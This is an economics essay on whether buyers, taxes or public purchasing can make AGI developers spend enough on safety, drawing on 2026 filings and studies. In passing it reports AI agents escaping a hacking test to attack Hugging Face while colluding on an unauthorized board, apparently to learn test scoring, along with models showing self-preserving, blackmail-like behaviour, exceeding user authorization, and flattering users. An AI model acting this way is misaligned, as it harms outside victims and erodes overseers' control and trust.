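# Market failures in AGI development, and whether taxes or public purchasing can make safe systems pay

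## What it means for a safe system to pay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies do most of the work towards it and largely decide how much money and time to spend on safety. A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, each following their own interest, leave people as a whole worse off than they need to be. Some people doubt that AGI development suffers from one, arguing that an unsafe system would find few buyers, so a company that wants profit will build a safe one. Others think governments first have to change the financial incentives. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, the economists Naudé and Dimitri recommended taxes on AI together with public purchasing, in which governments buy goods, services or research.

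### Where a developer stops, and where society would

A developer's first dollars of safety spending achieve the most because they fix faults that would quickly drive customers away. Later dollars achieve less. A developer that cares only about profit stops spending when the next dollar would bring back less than a dollar in sales won or lawsuits avoided. But safety spending also protects people who are neither the developer nor its customers. For society as a whole, spending should continue until the next dollar would return less than a dollar in total benefit to everyone, including the developer. Taxes, subsidies and public purchases are meant to close the gap between these two levels of spending.

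The same thing in symbols: let *s* be the dollars a developer spends on safety, B(*s*) what that spending brings back to the developer, and D(*s*) the expected harm to outsiders, which falls as *s* rises. The developer wants B(*s*) − *s* to be as large as possible, so it stops where B′(*s*) = 1, B′ being the return on the next dollar. Society wants B(*s*) − D(*s*) − *s* to be as large as possible, and its stopping point is where B′(*s*) − D′(*s*) = 1. Since more safety means less harm, D′ is negative, the left-hand side is larger than B′ alone, and society's point lies further along. If extra safety does nothing for outsiders, D′ is zero, the points coincide and a government has nothing to correct. (One simplification: B treats a developer's extra revenue as a gain to everyone, which is wrong where a safer product merely takes customers from a rival.)

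A safe system pays when the level of safety worth having for society is also the most profitable one for the company.

A developer's safety cost is the money, performance or time it gives up to make a system safe. A restaurant bears a similar cost when its cook throws out fish that is probably fine. Many writers on AI call this a "safety tax" or "alignment tax", which is confusing in a discussion that also covers real taxes. A developer can lose a lot of time. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in its October 2026 share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Demand for Claude was growing at the time.

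The harm D(*s*) is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so is not included in the price. A bus fare, for example, leaves out the harm that diesel fumes do to people on the pavement. A corrective tax, which economists call Pigouvian, charges whoever causes the harm an amount equal to it. A fuel duty set this way would make the bus company weigh fumes as it already weighs wages. Similarly, charging an AI developer D(*s*) would make its private sum equal to society's sum. Nearly all the difficulty lies in working out D.

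Two more terms describe other reasons a safe system may not pay. A public good, such as a street lamp, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Markets undersupply public goods because each person would rather have someone else pay. A published method for catching a deceptive AI model is similar because rivals can use it for free, so the company that paid for the research keeps only part of the benefit. Hidden quality is quality that the seller can judge better than the buyer can. For example, diners who cannot tell whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean will not pay extra for a clean one, so its owner has less reason to clean it.

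*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk in similar terms, as a failure to measure and reduce the private costs of AI and to price its externalities. The paper favors market remedies such as insurance and auditing, but does not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

### Safe for whom

How far apart the two stopping points lie depends on what "safe" means, and people use the word for rather different things.

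"Safe" can mean reliable for the customer: the code runs, the summary matches the document, and the software agent does not wipe the customer's database. Customers notice and care about this kind of safety. Moreira Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for how a firm values a risky AI investment: the expected return E(X) minus a penalty λσ(X), where σ(X) measures how widely the outcome may vary and λ measures how much the firm dislikes variation. An unreliable system lowers E(X) and raises σ(X), so a careful buyer values it less on both counts and the developer loses sales. But λ drops during periods of hype, and firms then accept more risk. E(X) is also only the buyer's own return, so it leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it.

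"Safe" can also mean resistant to misuse against third parties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples, and described the guardrails and restricted-access programmes the company uses to block them. Most customers will never attempt either, but they will notice when a guardrail refuses an innocent question, such as one from a chemistry teacher. The few customers who do want to hurt somebody would pay more for a system without guardrails, and the victims are not party to the sale. Spending on this sort of safety can therefore lower B(*s*) as well as D(*s*), and a developer that looked only at revenue might even make its system easier to misuse.

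Safety can also mean that a system is unlikely to escape human control, that is, to pursue ends nobody gave it and resist correction. Anthropic lists this risk separately from misuse. It warned investors that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", some of them "resembling blackmail", according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A customer would notice a small failure of control, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions on the customer's own network. But a system with a low probability of causing a disaster might work well every day until the disaster happened, and the customer would then bear only a small fraction of the loss.

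These meanings overlap. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch is unreliable and also slightly out of control, so a developer that trains this behavior away to please paying customers may also get some protection against worse failures. How much protection is an empirical question. The argument that profit alone is enough holds only if the answer is most of the protection needed, because reliability is the only one of these properties that an ordinary customer can both see and benefit from.

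### The developers and their buyers in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and several Chinese companies compete with them. Google, Meta and SpaceX earn most of their money from other businesses, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are a better guide to what people pay for AI models.

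Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for July to September 2026. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss was far larger than Anthropic's, at $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

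OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That figure, from early December, is the most recent. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated earlier, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the drop partly to different accounting.

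These figures are not equally reliable. Anthropic's 2025 figure is audited, because a US prospectus must include audited annual accounts. Interim quarters ordinarily are not audited, so it is safest to treat all of Anthropic's 2026 figures as unaudited. Every OpenAI figure here is unaudited and second-hand. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and does not have to publish accounts before then. The Straits Times points out that the two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion is only approximate.

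Firms are the main buyers. Anthropic charges mostly by use, and by the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them had brought in $10 million or more, and the five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue, Financial Express reports. Much of the money comes from coding, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At OpenAI, business customers accounted for more than half of revenue in the third quarter, according to Blake. OpenAI also has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Governments buy too, but these totals don't show how much. The mix of buyers matters because a customer spending $10 million a year, unlike a ChatGPT subscriber, can hire people to test what it buys and can bargain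 over the terms.

The profit a developer loses by delaying a release also depends on its margins. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, or 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. At those margins, holding back a finished model for a month of extra testing forgoes a lot of profit, at least where the model would have brought in new sales.

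Profit is not quite the only consideration. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. Such a company may go past the point where B′(*s*) = 1, though it is hard to tell from outside how far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do.

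### Models that no outsider buys

A good deal of AI use involves no sale, because developers run their own models to write code, design experiments and build the next model. Anthropic calculated that, at the prices it charges customers, its internal use of Claude would have cost more than its payroll (excluding pay in shares) every month since April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

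The pattern is similar for computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic does not publish the split. The larger share includes training models that Anthropic will later sell, so not all of it is use without a buyer.

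Internal use is a problem for the argument that buyers discipline developers, because no outside buyer can refuse the system. The developer still has its own reasons to want a reliable tool, and some reason to want a controllable one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor checked every action they took and blocked roughly one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. That figure doesn't show whether Anthropic spends too little on safety, which depends on what another dollar of safety work would have achieved and who would have benefited.

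When a company uses its own AI to speed up research, nobody who bears the outside harm takes part in the decision. Anthropic warned investors that this use may push its models' capabilities ahead of its safety work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data and found it developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, so others can check that finding only in part. A tax on sales, or a government preference for safer products, affects this internal use only indirectly.

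### The order of work

Someone who has to design a tax, a subsidy or a purchasing rule, or judge one, can take the job in this order:

1. See what buyers already reward. Public money spent on safety that customers would have paid for anyway is mostly wasted. Sales after the AI security incidents of 2026 are part of the evidence.
2. Diagnose the failure. Taxing harm does little for a buyer who cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and a certificate for buyers does little for a bystander.
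3. Size the correction. This means putting a number, however rough, on the harm that the next dollar of safety would prevent. An invented example makes it possible to compare the instruments on the same figures.
4. Choose the instrument, and with it the thing to charge or pay for. A charge on computing power reaches models that a developer uses internally; a charge on sales does not.
5. Check the result. A developer that earns money by passing a safety test has a reason to pass the test, and it may find a cheaper way to do that than making the system safer.

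## Whether buyers already make safety pay

The argument for leaving safety to the market is that buyers will pay for it out of self-interest. A company that uses an AI system loses money when the system makes mistakes, so it will pay more for one that makes fewer. Reliability becomes more valuable as the company hands over more of its work and its staff check less of the output, because each mistake then costs more. A system nobody can control is worse still, because its owner cannot get it to do the job. So unsafe systems find few buyers, a developer with a safer system takes customers from its rivals, and even a developer that cares only about profit spends a lot on safety. In the symbols used earlier, B(*s*) keeps rising steeply until little of the outside harm D(*s*) is left.

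### Who makes the argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a press event in Paris in June 2023, "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He compared worrying about human-level AI to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

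Aviation is a good case for the argument that buyers' demand makes safety pay. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane and its crew, and future passengers read about it. But aircraft makers must also satisfy government inspectors before they can sell anything, so the turbojet's safety doesn't show what buyers would have achieved alone. LeCun also assumes that the developer will realize in time that a system is unsafe.

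Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, also points to air travel, and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes companies willing to do business online. He runs a fund that invests in safety start-ups, including one that develops insurance standards for AI agents, so he has a financial stake in whether safety pays. But he thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from systems that pursue the wrong goals, and he wants public investment and international cooperation for those.

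Some people who want AGI soon argue more broadly that governments, company boards and the press will react so strongly to frightening AI failures that no developer will be able to release a very powerful system without convincing evidence that it is safe. A developer that thinks this even 50% likely should value a reliable method of control very highly. This may well be right. But most of this pressure would come from governments and the public rather than from customers, which makes it an odd reason for governments to do nothing. Another problem is that if a control method wins sales, the company that finds it has a reason to keep it from its rivals.

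A more modest argument is that some safety work pays for itself within a year or so. The usual example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This costs money, but customers prefer the resulting model because it is less abusive and more useful. Developers don't know in advance which safety work will be profitable, so researchers can help by finding more of it. This argument is hard to disagree with because it can be true even if society also needs safety work that isn't profitable.

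### When accidents cost the customer

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out a mathematical model of the demand argument for ordinary errors. The example is a group of travel agencies that compete with each other and rent the same chatbot from one AI provider. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but now and then it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can all make such accidents rarer by paying for extra safety training. In the basic model the provider itself loses nothing when an accident happens. Events run in this order:

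1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until supply meets demand.

An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here *a* is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, *b* is the size of the accident costs, and β is how quickly extra data reduces them. N is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the agency's own data *k* and the provider's data *n*. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because that data fits the agency's work less well.

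Each agency chooses *k* to maximize −Ab/N^β − λk, where λ is the price of a unit of safety data and A is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one. Its target is N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), the point where the next unit of data saves exactly what it costs. The agency adds only enough data to bring the provider's total up to this target, and adds nothing if the provider's data already reaches it.

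Competition affects safety through A. An agency with lower accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but they are mostly a transfer within the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as large for a single agency as for the industry, where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration, A is 2.33 times as large, and the agencies aim for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximize their joint profit.

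That is too much for the industry's shareholders, but not necessarily for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates what would be best for market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus consumers' gains from trade. By this standard, the agencies aim about 3% too low with the same numbers. If their products are more alike (γ = 0.8), they aim about 9% too high. So competition can bring firms fairly close to the right amount of safety for errors they pay for themselves. But market welfare doesn't directly include the harm accidents do to consumers. And adding competitors doesn't always increase safety, because competition also reduces the profits that an agency protects by avoiding accidents.

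The provider also has a reason to invest, even though it bears none of the cost of accidents, because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot. But if the two sides bargain over a subscription fee with equal bargaining power, the provider keeps only half of what its extra safety training is worth to the agencies while paying the whole cost. If ρ is also 0.5 and the agencies still add some data of their own, the provider collects roughly a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they don't, because each bargains separately after the provider has already made its choice. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* invest too little, because when the agencies leave all the safety training to the provider, their rivalry raises what they will pay for safety, which strengthens its incentive to invest.

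In this model, the effect of a government safety minimum depends on whether it applies to the agencies' customer-facing chatbots or to the provider's AI model. A minimum for the chatbots has no effect if it is below the agencies' own target. Above that target, it raises total safety, and the provider never invests less as a result. A minimum for the provider's AI model makes the provider collect more data, but the agencies then cut back. Until the provider's data alone reaches the agencies' target, the rule only shifts spending on safety from the agencies to the provider, and total safety stays the same. Very strict rules of either kind can make the chatbot unprofitable, in which case the agencies stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

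Subsidies work in a similar way. When agencies add their own data, a subsidy to them raises the total, while a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces what the agencies would have spent. When agencies add nothing, only a subsidy to the provider helps. Tsoy notes that a government could finance part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the participants, which would in effect make the joint payment the agencies couldn't arrange. Fines for accidents raise *b*, and therefore safety, at no cost to the government, but they lower profits. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the agencies for it.

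Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model. The formula for *c* describes small, frequent accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data, not a single event that could ruin the provider, the agencies and many other people. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, which is reasonable for bad legal advice but less so for guardrails that sometimes refuse innocent requests. It includes no reward for being first. An extension suggests that adding a second provider would lower fees and leave safety unchanged, but this is little evidence of what would happen among developers racing each other.

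### What has to be true of the buyer

Taken as a claim about all safety, and not just about the travel agency's kind, the demand argument requires that:

- the buyer bears the harm;
- the buyer can tell a safe system from an unsafe one;
- a safer alternative is on sale;
- the buyer hears about a fault before it does serious damage;
- there is an outside buyer in the first place.

A travel agency bears much of the harm from its chatbot's bad advice because it loses the customer, but it bears none of the harm when somebody uses the same underlying model to break into a hospital's computers. That second harm is an externality, which the agency will consider only if a court or regulator makes it pay. Even then, no company can pay more than it is worth, so companies will underweight the largest harms.

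Whether buyers can recognize safety depends on how often a system's faults appear. Buyers will notice within a week if a system gets one task in twenty wrong, but rare faults are much harder to find. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a buyer would need about three million trials without a failure. Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a deceptive system might not. Buyers could rely on an auditor or a government institute to check AI systems, just as people who can't read an engineer's report on a bridge trust an authority that can, provided that the checker had reliable tests.

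Warning people about a fault in an AI system is not always enough to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label and others saw one of three increasingly explicit warnings. The label that described sycophancy's effects on people slightly lowered participants' ratings of the answers (by 0.14 standard deviations), but none of the labels much reduced the chatbot's influence on them. Evidence on seals of approval is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which such trust labels increased people's trust in AI and another that found no increase. A label that raises trust is useful only if the labelled system deserves that trust.

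Buyers have alternatives, at least among products of similar ability. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives app developers access to many companies' models, after the release of three new models. Customers adopted the better models within a few weeks, and users of the same app often used several models side by side. These customers, who mostly write software or run character chatbots, switch more readily than ordinary users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks.

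Easy switching rewards safety only if buyers can get a safer model without giving up much else. Customers buy speed, price, ability and safety together, and ability may well decide which model they choose. In 2025, some people who follow AI closely and worry about it admitted switching to new models that lied more than the old ones, because the new ones were much more capable. This is only an anecdote, but one would expect these customers to be the most careful.

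Customers often hear of faults late. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) collected 1,901 AI incidents and matched them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered only half of the matched incidents, nearly always under a type of risk the company had already disclosed, and they covered system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosures catch up with incidents only where somebody can hold the company to account. Filings are written for investors, and a customer is more likely to learn of a fault from the news or from its own losses. Learning late is tolerable when faults are small, because the market can punish the developer after the first few accidents, which benefits the remaining customers. It does not protect customers from a fault that causes a disaster the first time it seriously appears.

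A developer that uses its own model internally has no customer to lose, so in that case the argument depends entirely on the developer's judgment and its share of the possible loss.

### What people will pay for

Researchers have started to measure what AI users will pay for, though they have mostly studied privacy. In Zou's June 2026 survey, each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company might read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how strongly each feature and the price influenced the choices, then divided each feature's effect by the effect of price to get a value in dollars. Users placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations,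 and they valued this more when the task was sensitive. Nobody in the survey paid for a plan, and Zou works for a company called Profound.

Taking the $11.20 literally would be a mistake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life, and the median was $8.99 a month for an agent to help with work and $2 for one to help with mental health and emotional support. One privacy feature is surely not worth more than the entire product, so either at least one of these methods gives misleading amounts or the samples differ a lot. *What to Delegate* also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust had no significant relation to the amount. If this applies to safety, a reputation for it might bring in more customers without allowing a higher price.

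In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta showed 1,989 Americans different versions of an AI service. They found that making it free sharply increased interest and that privacy also affected demand.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to testing a safety certificate. It let participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. On average they bid close to the theoretically optimal amount, and people who used the personalized AI service bid more than theory predicted. This gives reason to hope that buyers will reward safety. But the label removed all doubt, as the paper points out, and real certificates rarely can. The leak would also have hurt only the bidder.

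Surveys that only ask people whether they would pay more deserve less weight. In a survey reported in Bernama's *Usercentrics*, 52% of consumers worldwide said they would pay extra, 7% on average, for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. The company Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, commissioned the survey.

The best experimental evidence that users can reject a bad quality in AI concerns flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to none. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, compared with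 59 points for the sycophantic one.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice with real consequences, though the evidence for this last effect was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery. Developers may have already found the amount of flattery that users like best, which isn't zero and isn't necessarily what is best for users. Still, the result counts against the simple prediction that competition will make chatbots ever more flattering.

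In all of these studies, the feature protects, or at least affects, the person who pays. None of them measured what customers would pay for a model that is harder to use for a cyberattack on somebody else, or less likely to escape control. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by adding to Zou's plans a feature that protects only strangers. Testing the people who choose software for large companies would be even better, because firms are the main buyers and nearly all of this evidence comes from consumers.

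### What customers did after real incidents

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that many of them mocked it online. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Complaints worked quickly, but OpenAI later said that users who tried the update in small tests before its release had seemed to like it, so the market signal had favored the flattering version until the flattery became embarrassing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers. Some of those who objected missed its warmth, which isn't quite the same as flattery. Users did not leave ChatGPT in large numbers over the episode, and it had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the figure Conlon and Schwardmann cite.

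In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and apologized. The US Defense Department announced a contract with the company less than a week later. Zou found that in June 2026 about 20% of AI users had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% relied on it as their main assistant. Without the same survey from before July 2025, there is no way to know whether the posts reduced that share, and Grok was never close to ChatGPT in popularity.

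The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was much more serious. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

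Several of the demand argument's premises failed in this incident. The agents were working on an internal test, so no customer had bought anything, and the victim was an outside company. OpenAI was also slow to find out. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI established only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

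OpenAI's customers don't seem to have minded much, since its reported revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter. But this is weak evidence that buyers don't care about safety:

- Revenue might have grown faster without the attack. If it would otherwise have risen by 60%, the attack cost OpenAI about $700 million in a quarter when sales still went up.
- OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, on September 3. Customers who disliked the attack may have liked the new model more.
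- Large companies often buy under contracts and build software around one supplier's models, so many of those that wanted to leave could not have done so by September.
- There was no obviously safer place to go. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had breached three organizations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
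- The attack didn't hurt OpenAI's customers. Their staying says little about how they would respond to a fault that did.

OpenAI's annualized revenue then stopped growing for two months, which is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, for similar reasons. Data on individual customers would be far more informative than totals. One could compare the renewal rates of banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a security failure, with those of other customers before and after July. OpenAI has this data and has no particular reason to publish it.

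A decision OpenAI made two months after the attack is better evidence of some commercial pressure. The company had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized it to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter, yet it gave up the sales from a new flagship model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developers will sell anything that works.

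OpenAI's reasons for not selling the model are harder to determine. Perhaps it thought customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their own networks, as the demand argument predicts. It may equally have feared lawsuits or regulators after the summer's events, or its managers may have thought the release would be wrong. The motive matters for policy, because fear of regulators is an effect of government and not a substitute for it. The decision also fits LeCun's "you just don't build it" rather badly, since OpenAI built the model, discovered the fault afterwards and then chose not to sell it.

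The fault was easy to find and would have annoyed paying customers, which made OpenAI's decision easier. That decision is a poor guide to what a developer would do with a model that passes internal tests, pleases customers and has a small chance of causing a disaster for other people.

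## The market failures, and how to tell which one is at work

Four market failures can stop a developer from doing safety work that is worth more than it costs: harm to third parties, capped loss, hidden quality, and safety knowledge that rivals can copy. Several often occur together, but each needs a different correction.

### An invented example

Suppose a frontier developer is about to build a new model. Over one development cycle, extra safety work would cost it $10 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $5 trillion of harm in total. Courts would make the firm pay for that harm until its money ran out, so it could lose at most $800 billion.

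The safety work is worth 1% of $800 billion to the firm, or $8 billion. That is less than the $10 billion cost, so the firm won't do it. Society as a whole, including the firm, would gain 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. In the earlier notation, B(*s*) would rise by $8 billion, and D(*s*), the harm that outsiders bear without compensation, would fall by $42 billion.

The firm in this example estimates the risk correctly. It would pay up to $8 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point, while society would want it to pay up to $50 billion. A $10 billion project is therefore worthwhile for the firm only if it cuts the risk by at least 1.25 points, but worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by at least 0.2 points. A tax, subsidy or public purchase would have to bring about the $10 billion projects that cut the risk by between 0.2 and 1.25 points.

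### Harm to third parties

Customers, like developers, have little financial reason to protect outsiders. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a hypothetical person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. This person believes that relying on such AI systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and objects to this, but choosing the AI lawyer once adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

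Sometimes the people harmed can reach a deal with whoever is causing the harm. If a restaurant's fan keeps four neighbors awake, they can split the price of a quieter one, or the owner can give them free dinners. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain their way to an efficient result if it is clear who has which rights and bargaining is easy. Diesel fumes are harder to deal with because they affect a whole city, but a city government can measure them and set limits. Greenhouse gases are harder still, because they cross borders and there is no world government to limit them. Harms that are years away also give people less reason to act. A homeowner will fix a roof that has ten years left, because buyers will pay more for the house, but a politician has no similar way to profit now from preventing a disaster that would happen after they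 leave office.

A catastrophic AI accident would be global and possibly delayed, and people disagree about whether the danger is real. For these reasons, some economists who normally favor free markets think AI is an exception.

The example shows how bargaining fails. Spread evenly over eight billion people, the $42 billion benefit to outsiders is about $5.25 each. The firm needs another $2 billion to make the work worthwhile, so 25 cents from each person would be enough, and everyone would gain. But collecting the 25 cents would cost more than 25 cents, and each person would rather leave it to the others. Future generations would gain too, but they cannot vote, sue or bargain, as the economist and minister Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

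Some people reply that the real problem is weak property rights. If everyone had an enforceable right not to be put at risk, a developer would have to buy their consent, and AI might make it much easier for millions of people to bargain. This could help with smaller harms. But a right protects people only while somebody can enforce it, and an AI system that escaped human control might bring down the governments that enforce it. People would also need to know which systems are dangerous before they could agree on a price. In practice, a government would probably have to bargain on everyone's behalf, which is close to what a tax or subsidy already does.

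The test for whether harm to third parties is the problem is whether the developer would do the safety work if the victims were its own customers. If it would, the correction is to charge it for the harm or pay it to prevent the harm.

### Capped loss

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the accident as if it would cause only $30,000. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million might spend too little on safety when it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

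Let *p*(*s*) be the chance of an accident after the firm spends *s* on safety, H the harm and W the most the firm can lose. The best level of spending for society minimizes *s* + *p*(*s*)H. It is reached when −*p*′(*s*)H = 1, the point where the next dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm. A firm that isn't especially risk-averse minimizes *s* + *p*(*s*)W instead and stops where −*p*′(*s*)W = 1. Once H is larger than W, further increases in H don't change how much the firm spends. A firm worth $800 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 trillion of harm or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to focus on preventing the larger one.

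The $5 trillion and $800 billion in the example come from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. In a passage quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), Ball imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball concludes that it has little incentive to prevent such a disaster if prevention is costly now.

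Baker thinks "little incentive" is too strong and tries to measure the shortfall. He assumes that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so preventing it is worth $500 million to society. Much of the company's value is goodwill, which would vanish in a crisis, so he caps its loss at $400 billion, which makes prevention worth only $40 million to the company. That seems too low, because although victims might collect only $400 billion, the owners would still lose shares worth $800 billion. Prevention should therefore be worth about $80 million to them.

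Baker also models the case where the first dollars of safety spending achieve the most. The company then spends $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million, so an incentive 12.5 times too small makes spending only about 2.6 times too small. (If the loss is $80 million instead of $40 million, the company spends about $19 million.) But the last dollars still matter because the harm is so large. When the company stops at $13.3 million, the remaining expected harm to society is about $109 million, compared with $8.7 million if it had spent $35.2 million.

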